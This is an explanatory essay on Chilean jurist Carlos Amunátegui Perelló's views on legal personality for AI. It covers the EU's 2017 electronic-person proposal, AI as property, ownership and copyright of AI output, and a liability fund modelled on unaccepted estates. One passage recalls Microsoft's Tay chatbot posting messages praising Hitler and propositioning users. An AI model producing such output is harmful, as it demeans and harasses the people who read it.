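# Carlos Amunátegui Perelló on legal personality for AI systems

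## What is legal personality, and what did the European Parliament propose for robots in 2017?

Carlos Amunátegui Perelló is a Chilean jurist who holds a chair at the law faculty of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile and works mainly on Roman and civil law. According to his publisher's profile, Tirant's *Carlos Amunátegui Perelló*, he has written seven monographs and more than 150 articles, and he helped to design the reform that added "neurorights", legal protections for the brain and its activity, to the Chilean constitution. His short book on AI, *Arcana Technicae*, came out in April 2020 according to the publisher, Tirant lo Blanch, though Balmaceda Hoyos (2026), in *Book review*, dates it 2021. One of the questions he considers in it is whether an algorithm could have legal personality. The European Parliament raised the same possibility for robots in 2017, and most of the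 later debate starts from its text.

### Persons and things

Legal personality is the capacity, granted by law, to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Civil-law systems, which descend from Roman law and cover most of continental Europe and Latin America, distinguish persons, who have that capacity, from things, which persons can own, sell, lend or damage. A thing cannot owe money, so if a roof tile falls on a parked car, the car's owner has to find a person who must pay for the damage.

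The category of legal persons has not always matched that of human beings. Roman slaves were human but had no legal personality, and their owners could buy and sell them. Today all human beings are legal persons, and so are some entities that are not human, as Pelloso (2023) notes in *Domination and Submission*.

Article 54 of the Chilean Civil Code divides persons into natural persons and legal persons. Under article 55, all individuals of the human species are persons, whatever their age, sex, lineage or condition. Article 545 defines a legal person as "a fictitious person, capable of exercising rights and contracting civil obligations", which others can represent in and out of court (both quoted in Vargas, 2022, *Persona Natural y Persona Jurídica*). Because a legal person is fictitious, people can sue a company without believing that it thinks or wants anything.

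Companies count as persons because it is convenient. Suppose twenty people pool their money to run a ferry. The shipyard has to contract with all twenty, and the contract becomes a nuisance whenever one of them dies or sells their share. If they form a company, it owns the boat and owes the money for fuel, and an injured passenger knows whom to sue. Pelloso calls this "instrumental personality", which lawmakers modelled on human beings so that an organisation could own property, make contracts, owe debts and appear in court.

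The fiction doesn't require a group of people either. The current Article 545, in Portal Transparencia's *Código Civil*, covers foundations as well as corporations, and a founder creates a foundation by committing property to a purpose of general interest. Hugo Hanisch quotes an early draft of the Code that lists the collective and "moral" beings capable of rights and duties. The list includes the unaccepted inheritance, a dead person's estate that no heir has yet taken up, alongside the nation, the cities and the public charities. The definition now in force doesn't mention it, but the draft shows that nineteenth-century Chilean lawyers could think of ownerless property as a kind of person, which makes it a little less strange to consider treating a machine similarly.

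### Two reasons for granting personality

All of the reasons so far are practical. Legal personality gives people a defendant to sue and assets to collect from. The other kind of reason is moral worth. We recognise a newborn child as a person because of what the child is, and it would be wrong to ask first whether doing so is useful.

Moral personhood and legal personality are easy to confuse because lawyers use the same word for both. In *Robot as Legal Person*, the Brazilian private-law scholar Avila Negri insists on separating them, and adds that a court may recognise particular legal rights without deciding that their holder is a person in either sense. He finds it fairly uninteresting to ask whether the law can make an AI system a person, since it already does so for corporations. Whether it should depends on the reason for doing so. Being able to sue a robot might be useful even if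 robots feel nothing, but an argument about compensation would not show that a robot has dignity.

Both reasons appear in consecutive paragraphs of Amunátegui Perelló's newspaper column *Consciencia, personalidad e Inteligencia Artificial* (2020). He connects a possible company-like status with paying for harm, and fundamental rights with the capacity to suffer.

### The resolution of 16 February 2017

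Fortune (2016) reported on a draft European Parliament motion under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German engineering association, told reporters that this might happen in 50 years but not in 10. A study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", as the legal news service Out-Law reported. Parliament still kept the electronic person in the version it adopted, but dropped the reference to its rights.

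The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), procedure number 2015/2103(INL), is a request to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation. Parliament cannot normally propose EU legislation itself. Adopting the text on 16 February 2017 did not change anyone's liability.

The members noted that, under existing rules, a robot cannot itself be liable. A victim can recover from a manufacturer, operator, owner or user if the harm traces back to that person, who could have foreseen and avoided it, and in some cases even without fault. The members feared that once machines could learn from their own experience, harm could no longer be traced in this way, and a victim would be unable to identify anyone who had to pay. They defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, described it as "purely technological",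 and offered no theory of robot minds. They were thinking mostly of machines with bodies. Their suggested criteria for a "smart robot" include at least a minor physical support, which would exclude a program running on a distant server.

Under paragraph 56, responsibility for harm "must lie with a human and not a robot" for the time being. The members wanted liability to be proportional to the instructions a person had given the robot and to the robot's degree of autonomy, so that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility.

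The electronic person comes three paragraphs later, at the end of a list. The opening words of paragraph 59 matter, because commentators often leave them out. Parliament called on the Commission, when it assessed the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and then gave examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as they do for cars;
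- (b) a compensation fund, which would do more than cover the cases that insurance misses;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into such a fund, or who joins in taking out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, with either a single fee when the robot goes on the market or regular payments over its lifetime;
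- (e) a registration number for each robot in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the fund's contributors and the limits of its liability for damage to property;
- (f) in the long run, a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", with electronic personality possibly extending to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

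Options (a) to (e) need no new kind of legal person. Together they already provide a fund, a public record of what is in it and a way for a victim to find it, which is most of what one would want from a company-like status. Option (f) would make the robot itself the debtor. The members didn't explain where the robot would get its assets, though presumably they had the funds from the earlier options in mind.

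The annex, which sets out what Parliament wanted in the proposed law, is more modest than the list. In it, Parliament asked for registration, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund, but not electronic personhood. It also repeated a safeguard from the main text that, except for damage to property, no rule should reduce what a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. This seems to confine the limited liability of option (c) largely to property damage.

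The electronic person was the last of six examples in the European Parliament's 2017 request for study, and Parliament suggested it only for "the long run". The case for it rested entirely on usefulness, though many critics thought Parliament was claiming something grander.

### The open letter and the Commission

In spring 2018, a group of experts sent the Commission a letter asking it not to create the status. Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, wrote the letter, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported more than 150 signatories that April, and by 8 June there were 257.

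The signatories argued that Parliament had overrated the machines. In their view, the claim that nobody could be held liable for a self-learning robot came from a superficial understanding of unpredictability and a picture of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction", as quoted by Gizmodo. They also objected on legal grounds that no existing model of personality fits robots. If a robot were a person in the way a human being is, it would hold human rights, among them dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, and these would conflict with the rights of actual humans. They said a robot could not be a person in the way a company is either, because that requires human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot has none.

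The human-rights argument seems weak against the text that Parliament passed. A status that consists of a duty to pay for damage brings no right to citizenship, and Parliament had not said that it wanted to model the status on the natural person. The argument would have been stronger against the 2016 draft. The sociologist James Hughes agreed that current robots should have no rights, but he told Gizmodo that the argument was circular because it assumes that only humans can have rights.

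The company argument is harder to dismiss, because companies do act through people, but those people may be less essential than the signatories supposed. Pelloso describes a scheme by the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern that uses gaps in US company law. A founder sets up a limited liability company, binds it by agreement to act as a piece of software determines, transfers the software and hardware to it, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. Other scholars have reacted with horror, and perhaps legislators should close the gaps. But if Bayern is right about the law, a company with nobody behind it is possible, and opponents have to argue that it is a bad idea.

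Some of the better objections were separate from these two arguments. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed, told Gizmodo that electronic personality would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She also doubted that unpredictable behaviour was a new problem, since cats make autonomous decisions too and nobody holds them legally responsible. At a Utrecht seminar described on RENFORCE Blog, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of person, since this is a matter for national civil law.

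The Commission did not take up the idea. It responded to the resolution on 16 May 2017 with plans that the National Law Review summarises as covering product liability and safety, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding. Pelloso traces the rejection to the Commission's AI strategy of 25 April 2018, which came within weeks of the open letter. The Commission had already been working along other lines for a year, so the timing alone does not show that the letter caused the rejection.

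### The case against, and Parliament's change of mind

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the Commission, made a more careful argument against the electronic person in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The report accepts that legal personality is flexible. Companies have only some of the rights that humans have, and in theory a robot could be a person with duties but no rights. But civil liability is paid out of property, so a victim could recover nothing from a robot without assets.

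The experts considered what would happen if a self-driving car were itself liable for the damage it caused. Someone would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it money. If the money didn't cover the damage, the victims would go after whoever profits from the car, much as creditors of a company with no assets try to reach its shareholders. If there were enough to pay what existing law would have awarded, the car's legal personality would be only a formality. Either way, they thought it better to place liability on the people and companies who control the risk.

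This is a strong argument against replacing the operator's liability with legal personality. It is weaker where no operator can be found, which was the case that had originally worried Parliament. The experts answered that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be reduced to risks attributable to some existing person, and that new laws directed at individuals should deal with the rest.

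By October 2020 Parliament had come round to much the same view. In its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it stated that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It still accepted that tracing a particular harm to a particular human decision may be impossible, a difficulty that had led it to consider a new kind of debtor in 2017. It now proposed to hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, with strict liability (liability without fault) for high-risk autonomous systems. Where a system had several operators, a victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the operators would settle the shares among themselves. A parallel report on intellectual property, which Parliament's press service summarised in *Making Artificial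 Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, also ruled out legal personality for AI, so that only humans could be inventors.

The EU has since legislated less than Parliament asked for, and has kept liability with existing legal persons. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. As adopted in 2024, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive covers those placed on the market up to that date. Under both product liability directives, the victim of a defective robot claims against its manufacturer, or in some cases its importer or supplier.

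## What legal status does he say AI systems have today?

Pizzetti (2025) finds that EU law still classes AI systems as goods, not persons. Amunátegui Perelló (2021) reaches the same conclusion for Chile from much older material. His article, *Producciones de agentes artificiales*, asks who owns what AI systems produce and whether copyright protects it. He first had to settle what the systems themselves are in law, which takes up more than half of the article.

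He calls AI systems artificial agents, meaning algorithms that a computer runs to do what would require cognition in a human. In his terms, robots are the agents that can act on the physical world. The rest only deliver results through a screen, a loudspeaker or some other output.

### Things, because the law offers nothing else

Amunátegui Perelló begins with the division between persons and things, whose modern form he traces to the nineteenth-century German jurist Savigny. In Savigny's system, persons form legal relationships by exercising their will, and a thing is a portion of unfree nature over which they exercise it. Without asking whether an AI system has a will, Amunátegui Perelló observes that, at the time of writing, everyone treats artificial agents as things and that they have none of the attributes of personality. He concludes that we have no grounds for considering them anything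 else.

He limits this claim to the law in force at the time of writing. In the same paragraph he grants that there are quite a few arguments for giving artificial agents a status of their own, and he cites the European Parliament's 2017 resolution among them. A legislature could act on those arguments without contradicting him. His claim rests on the law having only two categories, persons and things, so whatever the law has not made a person is a thing. An opponent could refute this only with a statute or judgment that gives an AI system rights, not with a theory of machine minds.

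### Corporeal and composite things

Article 565 of the Chilean Civil Code divides things into corporeal ones, which really exist and which the senses can perceive, and incorporeal ones, which consist of mere rights, such as a debt someone owes you. The distinction goes back to the Roman jurist Gaius, who classed land, a slave, a garment, gold and silver as corporeal, and things such as inheritances and obligations as incorporeal. The French Civil Code dropped the distinction, but Andrés Bello kept it when he drafted the Chilean code. The classification affects how a thing changes hands and how someone can become its owner by possessing it for long enough.

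Amunátegui Perelló argues, mainly by elimination, that an artificial agent is corporeal, because it is not a right and so can't be incorporeal. He acknowledges the objection that an algorithm is a procedure, which nobody can touch, but replies that an agent is more than its algorithm. Any program needs a unit to take in data, a processor and an output unit. When it runs, people can perceive its immaterial part as an image, a sound or something else.

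The reply depends on treating all those parts as one thing, so he borrows a classification from another Roman jurist, Pomponius, who distinguished single bodies, like a stone or a beam; bodies made of parts joined together, like a building, a ship or a cupboard; and separate bodies under one name, like a flock. Amunátegui Perelló thinks an artificial agent belongs with the ship, because its elements form a unit by performing a function together. Every part of Pomponius's ship was physical, though, so Amunátegui Perelló is extending the idea when he applies it to an algorithm joined to a machine.

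The step seems fine for a self-driving car, because the buyer gets the chassis, sensors and software together, and they are useless apart. A trained language model on a server is a harder case. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. The developer may keep it on a cloud company's machine, while a customer reads the answers on their own phone. If the composite thing includes the server and the phone, nobody owns all of it. If it includes only the weights, only the output can be perceived. But Amunátegui Perelló treats the output as something the agent produces, as a cow produces a calf, so perceiving the output doesn't show that the agent itself can be perceived.

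In a passage that Amunátegui Perelló reproduces in a footnote, Gaius says that the right to gather crops from someone's land is incorporeal, even though the crops are corporeal. Gaius was writing about rights, so the passage doesn't settle whether software is corporeal, but it suggests that a perceptible result is not enough to make its source corporeal.

His argument by elimination also has a gap. He remarks that article 565 is slightly incoherent, because some things cannot be perceived by the senses and are not rights either. If so, showing that a model is not a right doesn't show that it is corporeal. It could be one of these exceptions, which Chilean lawyers call ideal things (*cosas ideales*). The most defensible version of his view is probably that an installed, running agent is a corporeal thing, while the weights alone might be an ideal one. Both are still things, so the conclusion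 that matters most for personality holds.

Chile's intellectual property statute, Law 17.336, also protects computer programs by copyright, so one person can own the agent as an object while another holds the copyright in its code. Amunátegui doubts that this protection covers much of a neural network. The programmer designs the network, but its abilities come from training on examples, and he thinks it debatable whether copyright covers what a model has learned, which is the most valuable part of it. Trade secrecy seems to him the only way to protect such a model completely, but he calls it highly problematic. Our developer with a file of weights on a rented server may therefore have rather weak property rights in the model, even though nobody doubts that it is a thing.

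### Who owns what an agent produces

Under article 643 of the Code, the owner of a thing becomes the owner of whatever it produces. Lawyers call this accession and call the products fruits. Amunátegui Perelló applies the rule directly to artificial agents, whether the fruit is a physical object made by a robot or information.

His example is a company that owns a program for forecasting the price of copper. The forecast is a natural fruit of the program, and the company owns it just as the owner of an orchard owns the apples. If the company sells the forecast to a trader for 500,000 pesos, the money is a civil fruit, meaning income that a thing earns through a transaction. If the company instead leases the program to the trader for a year, the trader owns the forecasts made that year and the company gets the rent. The result is the same if the trader holds a usufruct, a right to use another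 person's thing and keep its fruits. The program itself owns nothing in any of these cases. These rules come from articles 781, 790 and 1919 of the Code, which also apply to farms and cattle.

Article 644 describes natural fruits as what nature gives, with or without the help of human industry, and a copper forecast doesn't fit that description well. Amunátegui Perelló relies instead on the Roman jurist Ulpian, who counted as fruit whatever grows on a property or can be gathered from it. Another difficulty is that a stranger who overhears a forecast can use it and leave the owner's copy intact. Accession therefore works well for deciding between owner and lessee but does much less to protect the forecast from everyone else, for which the company would need secrecy or copyright.

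### The comparison with Roman slaves

The fruits argument faced another obstacle, because the Chilean jurist Alejandro Guzmán Brito had written that ideal things do not produce natural fruits. A poem, for example, does not produce more poems on its own. Amunátegui Perelló accepts that this was traditionally correct but makes an exception for artificial agents, because they generate goods by their own activity. He writes in a footnote that they resemble Roman slaves in this respect, who produced fruits through their labour. In the main text, he adds in passing that the status of artificial agents is similar to that of slaves.

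The comparison goes no further. A Roman slave could cook, copy manuscripts or keep accounts, yet Gaius still listed slaves as things, between land and clothing. So there is already a legal precedent for a thing that works, and under it the proceeds went to the owner. If anything, this counts against the idea that skilled activity makes an AI system a person, since skill did not make a slave a person.

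The 2021 article on productions uses the slave analogy to explain who gets the fruits. It doesn't mention the *peculium*, a fund that Roman owners could let a slave manage, or propose a similar fund for machines, though readers who know the literature on robots and Roman law may expect it to. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, instead relates slavery to the search for accountability for AI and to the master's power over the slave. Balmaceda Hoyos reports that *Arcana Technicae* also uses Roman analogies for liability, as well as for ownership.

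### Songs, pictures and texts

Copyright would rarely protect a copper forecast, whoever made it, but it would protect a melody if a human had composed it, so the fruits rule is not enough for a melody made by an AI system. Amunátegui Perelló wrote in 2021 that countries treated such works differently. The US Copyright Office registered only works by human beings, a condition it had formally applied since at least 1973. Since 1988, British law had treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, although he knew of only one lawsuit on the point, and it left the question open. Chile's copyright statute seems to be written for human authors, and it expressly defines individual and joint works as the work of natural persons.

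He relies on article 8 of Law 17.336, which the legislature amended in 1990 to deal with computer programs. When someone commissions a program, the law presumes that the author has ceded the rights to them unless the two agree otherwise in writing. He argues that any image, tune or text an agent makes on a computer counts as a program because it can be expressed in source code, and that whoever uses the agent has, in a broad sense, commissioned the work from it. He concedes that the neighbouring rule on employees doesn't fit, because a model is not a worker, but he considers the words "por encargo" (on commission) broad enough to apply. The person who asked for the work, whether a human being or a company, would then hold the economic part of copyright, which lets its holder exploit the work and charge others for using it.

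Both steps are open to question. Amunátegui Perelló says that the pages of his article, typed on a computer, are a program in this sense, but then almost every modern novel would fall under a rule written for software. The commission rule also transfers the rights "of its author", but if the agent is a thing, it has no rights to transfer and is neither a contractor nor a worker. He is fairly cautious in his conclusions, where he calls it doubtful whether such works can be protected and then says that under article 8 they could be.

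He also has a practical reason for wanting the argument to succeed. If the law refuses to protect AI-generated works, people will probably claim to have made them themselves. He cites the American legal scholar Ryan Abbott, who reports that Siemens said in 2019 it had been unable to file for protection on several AI-generated inventions. Abbott also says that patent offices have likely been granting patents on such inventions for decades because nobody disclosed the AI's role. This evidence is partly conjecture and concerns only patents, but people would have much the same incentive to lie about who wrote a song.

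Moral rights are an author's personal rights in a work, such as the right to have one's name on it and to keep it intact. In Amunátegui's opinion, they protect something subjective that belongs to human nature and has no parallel in what an artificial agent makes, so protection for the agent's output should cover only the economic rights. He sees good arguments that the people who wrote the agent's code keep their moral rights in that code, even when an employer or client holds the economic rights, because moral rights are tied to the programmer as a human being.

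### Since 2021

He seems to have kept to this classification. Pelloso cites his 2023 chapter "Legal Status of Artificial Agents", from the proceedings of a conference at Padua, for the point that AI artefacts would still count as mere *res corporales* (corporeal things) under traditional legal labels.

Chile's AI bill, Boletín 16.821-19, seems unlikely to change that. President Gabriel Boric sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024) describes AI as a set of machine-based systems that infer outputs from inputs. CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the Chamber merged the bill with an earlier one from 2023, approved the result and passed it to the Senate. By then it had shrunk from 32 permanent articles to 18.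 Legal personality is not among the subjects that *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) lists for these articles: the law's purpose and scope, definitions and principles, a classification of uses by risk, support for innovation, confidentiality, and infringements and penalties.

The bill would place duties on providers, implementers, importers and distributors, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* explains, and these duties grow with the damage a system can do. The law already recognises all of these people and companies. The bill would give them more obligations concerning a thing, much as road traffic law does for car owners.

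In early November 2026, the Senate's committee on future challenges and science unanimously approved the bill in general, which made it ready for a floor vote. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The bill's final content is uncertain. The present government wants to replace the preventive, European-inspired model with a more flexible one, according to *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026), but it had not filed its text when the committee voted. *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA abrió nuevo* (Cooperativa, 2026) reports that people inside the government have raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the science minister's draft, including one to a tax break for technology firms.

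Amunátegui Perelló also criticizes the bill. He and his co-authors, another jurist and a mathematician, object that its general framework neglects the rules of each sector, and that it classifies risks in advance when one general-purpose model can serve many uses. They do not criticize it for leaving AI systems as things. They also repeat a complaint that the European model behind the bill leaves copyright and the liability of agents unresolved. If the Chilean law passes with the same gaps, courts will have to settle these questions under the general law, as Amunátegui Perelló tried to do for copyright in 2021.

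## Would he give AI systems legal personality, and for what purpose?

Amunátegui Perelló could answer the copyright question from a statute already in force, though in a rather strained way. Liability for harm fits the existing rules less easily, and here he is willing to consider a new status for AI. In a short column in the legal section of the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio on 3 September 2020, he writes that giving AI a status similar to that of legal persons or of an unaccepted inheritance "no parece descabellado" (does not seem far-fetched). His reason is that financial liability for its acts could then fall on a stable fund of assets. He adds that he does not mean fundamental rights in the constitutional sense.

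Amunátegui Perelló's proposal consists of that one cautious sentence. He also discusses legal personality in the second chapter of *Arcana Technicae*, alongside contracts and tort liability. In his 2026 review of the book, Balmaceda Hoyos doesn't report what Amunátegui Perelló concludes there, but he complains that the book, at 128 pages, engages little with competing theories.

### Regulating without a definition

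Amunátegui Perelló writes in the column that lawyers tend to assume they cannot regulate what they cannot define. Debates on AI therefore often open with a long dispute about the nature of intelligence, which he finds of little use, since nobody can define natural intelligence either. Death and humanity are also hard to define, but both have important legal consequences. He cites a Roman maxim that every definition is dangerous, and he would rather start with cases and build rules, concepts and principles from them, using what the legal system already contains.

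Amunátegui Perelló is concerned with decisions by machines that have no will and no subjective experience. He asks what effect a contract has when such an entity concludes it, how to establish liability for the acts of beings incapable of fault or intent, and who is liable when an algorithm discriminates arbitrarily. He calls these the truly relevant questions. He thinks lawyers can act on them where philosophy offers no insight and science is neutral, because the purpose of law is to build a just social order.

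This seems right for a judge deciding one accident. It works less well for his own suggestion, because a legislator who wants some systems to have a fund must say which ones. An artificial agent in his sense can be a self-driving car or a program that forecasts the price of copper, and hardly anyone would want every forecasting program to hold capital. He doesn't say which systems he would include. Legislators would have to choose the kinds of machine, but they could list them in a statute without defining intelligence, much as traffic laws list the vehicles that need insurance.

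### How an estate without an owner pays its debts

In Roman law some heirs, such as children still under their father's authority, inherited automatically. An outsider named in a will became heir only by accepting, and until then the estate had no owner, though its debts remained and its slaves went on working. During this period the jurists treated the estate, for certain purposes, as if it were a person. Florentinus, for example, allowed a creditor to take a guarantor for a dead man's debt before any heir had accepted, reasoning that the estate served in place of a person, as a municipality did.

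Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook with the force of law, contain a rule that comes closer still to AI. If a slave belonged to an estate that no heir had yet accepted, and the slave obtained a promise, the estate acquired the benefit. The slave, legally a thing with no living owner, could conclude a contract. Amunátegui Perelló doesn't mention this rule in the column, and it concerns what the estate gained rather than what it owed. But it shows why a Roman lawyer might not find the column's question about contracts entirely new.

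The Chilean Civil Code has a more practical arrangement. Under article 1240, a judge can declare an inheritance unaccepted and appoint a curator if, within fifteen days of the succession's opening, nobody has accepted it and no executor has taken charge of the assets. The curator looks after the property, collects what others owe the estate and pays its debts. Creditors can bring their claims against the curator. The job normally ends when an heir accepts. If the dead person has no other heirs, the State inherits.

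An estate can therefore owe and pay money although it has no will, cannot be at fault and feels nothing. The comparison also helps answer the open letter's objection that a robot, unlike a company, has no human beings behind it. An unaccepted estate has none either, at least for the moment, and a curator acts for it. The prevailing view in Chile is that such an estate isn't a legal person. If Amunátegui Perelló took the estate rather than the company as his model, he might be proposing something short of legal personality.

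The comparison is weaker on the source of the money. A dead person leaves assets, and the curator mostly settles old debts until an heir turns up. An AI agent starts with no assets, can go on causing new harm for years, and usually has a living owner.

His 2020 suggestion is compatible with his finding, a year later, that artificial agents are things. The 2021 article describes the law as it stands, while in the column he considers what it could become. The estate, the model for the new status, also helps to explain how the two positions fit together, because it is itself a thing for most purposes. Gaius lists it among incorporeal things, and Corral Talciani (2022), in *El derecho real de herencia*, points out that the Chilean Code, unlike the French one, classes the heir's right over an inheritance as a real right, meaning a right over a thing that holds without respect to any particular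 person.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that where a legislature has given a river personality, the person is strictly an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and the water remains an object. A Chilean legislator could likewise make the fund the debtor and leave the agent a thing. Amunátegui Perelló writes of giving the status to the entity itself, so he may not have meant this, but it would give him the stable fund without changing anything in the 2021 article.

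### When the fund is too small

He gives no figures, so this example is invented. A delivery robot with a fund of 50,000 euros starts a fire that does 80,000 euros of damage to a bakery. The fund pays out everything it has, which leaves the question of who bears the remaining 30,000 euros.

The two models in his sentence lead to different answers. If the robot is like an ordinary limited company, the investors lose only their 50,000 and the baker bears the rest. If it is like an inheritance, the answer depends on how the heir accepts it. A Chilean heir who accepts without conditions takes on the debts even where they exceed the assets, and would owe the baker 30,000 from their own money. An heir who accepts with the benefit of inventory owes only up to the value of what they inherit, so the baker again bears the rest. Amunátegui Perelló doesn't say which of these he has in mind, or whether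 the robot's owner would stay liable.

He also doesn't say who would pay into the fund. It could be the manufacturer, the owner or the user. Under the fruits rule, the robot's earnings from deliveries would go to its owner or lessee, so it could build up a fund from them only if the legislature changed that rule. Someone would also have to refill the fund after the fire so that there was money for the next victim.

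The main objection to such a fund is that makers and owners could use it to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the owner could have prevented the fire with a repair costing 6,000 euros, and the chance of a fire without it was one in ten. The expected damage was 8,000 euros, so the repair was worth making. But an owner who could lose only the 50,000 euros in the fund faced an expected loss of 5,000, and saved money by skipping the repair. If the manufacturer filled the fund, the owner had even less reason to make the repair. The Commission's expert group raised much the same worry in 2019 about a self-driving car with too little money of its own.

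A legislator could require more capital. A minimum of 80,000 euros would cover this fire, though not a larger one, and the money would sit idle in every robot that caused no damage. That would be hardest on small owners. Compulsory insurance is cheaper because it spreads the risk, and an insurer can require the repair before covering the robot. But insurance doesn't need a new legal status, since car owners already insure against accidents even though cars aren't legal persons.

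Leaving the owner liable for whatever the fund can't pay is probably the best reply. The baker gets the full 80,000 if the owner can pay, and the owner again has a reason to make the repair. The fund then seems to be for cases where the owner is insolvent. If the owner goes bankrupt owing a bank two million euros, a separate fund keeps 50,000 for the baker that the bank can't take. Chilean inheritance law already has a similar rule. A dead person's creditors can ask for the estate to be kept separate from the heir's own property, and they are then paid from it before the heir's creditors. A "stable" fund of this kind would be worth having even if the owner is solvent most of the time. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, proposes a separate pool of assets combined with several tiers of liability, which suggests that the two can work together.

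A fund leaves one of Amunátegui Perelló's own questions unanswered, though. It would give victims something to be paid from, but he says very little in the column about when it would owe them money. The general rule in article 2329 of the Chilean Code makes people pay for harm attributable to their malice or negligence, and he has just said that these agents are capable of neither. A baker who sued the robot's fund under that rule would have to prove the negligence of something that can't be negligent. The legislature would need to add strict liability or a rule attributing a human's fault to the fund.

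### His reading of the European resolution

Paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution contains a similar idea, though Amunátegui Perelló doesn't mention the Parliament in the column. Both concern paying for damage, and neither depends on a robot having a mind. But he writes about algorithmic models in general, while Parliament was thinking of robots, and he sets no date. He also begins with the assets, which paragraph 59(f) doesn't mention.

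Amunátegui Perelló does mention the resolution in the 2021 article, saying that it recommends granting such a status to establish the agents' liability. He is right about the purpose, but "recommends" is too strong, because the European Parliament only asked the Commission to study the idea.

The slip is easy to make because the resolution's full title includes the words "with recommendations to the Commission", and Henriquez (2024) likewise counts the creation and granting of electronic personality among those recommendations. Pérez Escolar (2025), in *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial*, is closer to the text when she writes that the idea reached EU documents only in a very secondary way.

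Little in the 2021 article depends on the word. In the same sentence, Amunátegui Perelló notes that some academics accuse people who refuse such a status of speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. He reports the accusation without adopting it. It would fit poorly with his column, because the accusation concerns the moral worth of machines and he wanted the status for the sake of the people they harm.

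### Suffering and fundamental rights

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) finds that neither accountability nor moral worth is yet a sufficient reason to give AI legal personality. Amunátegui Perelló is more open to the argument from accountability, but at least as firm in rejecting the argument from moral worth. He writes in the column that the reasons for giving an entity protection equivalent to human rights usually concern its capacity to experience the world and to suffer. Because an algorithm doesn't suffer, he argues that it should not have fundamental rights.

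His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within hours, after it posted messages admiring Hitler and propositioning users. He sees no reason why we shouldn't silence an artificial agent whose ideas bother us, though he says we could only put up with such outbursts from a human being.

That overstates how much we have to tolerate from people. A platform can suspend a user who behaves like Tay, and in Germany praising Nazi rule in public can be a crime. The example still suits his purpose, because a suspended user can at least complain of being wronged, and it is hard to see what Tay could have complained of. The harder cases involve other people's rights. If a government had ordered Microsoft to shut Tay down, the company might have objected in its own name, and so might users who wanted to read the tweets.

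Companies are also a difficulty for the suffering test. They feel nothing, but the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and Chilean companies also go to court over their constitutional property rights. Amunátegui Perelló writes that the reasons "usually" concern suffering, which allows for such exceptions. But a legislator who gave AI systems a status modelled on the company could not assume that the systems would have no constitutional rights, and would have to specify in the statute which ones, if any, came with the fund.

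His argument about consciousness is less convincing. He writes that because we don't know what consciousness is, we are unlikely to reproduce it artificially. That is some reason to doubt that anyone could build a conscious machine by design, but a much weaker reason to doubt that someone could build one by accident. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Not knowing what consciousness is also keeps us from saying with much confidence which systems lack it.

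His own point that a neural network's abilities come from training makes it easier to imagine developers producing consciousness by accident. If they routinely produce abilities that they didn't write and can't fully explain, their failure to understand consciousness is weak evidence that they won't produce it, though that doesn't mean they will.

His argument is stronger when he rejects the idea that consciousness must emerge once a network has enough interactions, which he calls little more than magical thinking, because size alone is a poor reason to expect experience. He adds that trees apparently have forms of communication and consciousness without neural networks, citing an ecology article on forest nest webs. If that were true, consciousness wouldn't require a neural network, but a neural network might still have it. Anyone willing to credit trees with consciousness should probably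 be slower to deny it to machines.

Aguilar Blanc (2023), in *El despertar de las máquinas*, treats the question as open and describes opposing views on whether consciousness could arise in a purely material system. He thinks consciousness matters mainly because a moral agent needs it to weigh dilemmas from a first-person point of view. Amunátegui Perelló asks only whether a being can suffer, which a newborn child can do long before it can weigh anything. This test is better for deciding whom we can wrong, but it makes his refusal conditional on AI systems being unable to suffer. Within a few lines he moves from "unlikely" to stating flatly that algorithms do not suffer. If some future system could suffer, his own reasoning would count in favour of giving it rights.

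## How does his view compare with those of other legal scholars writing in Spanish?

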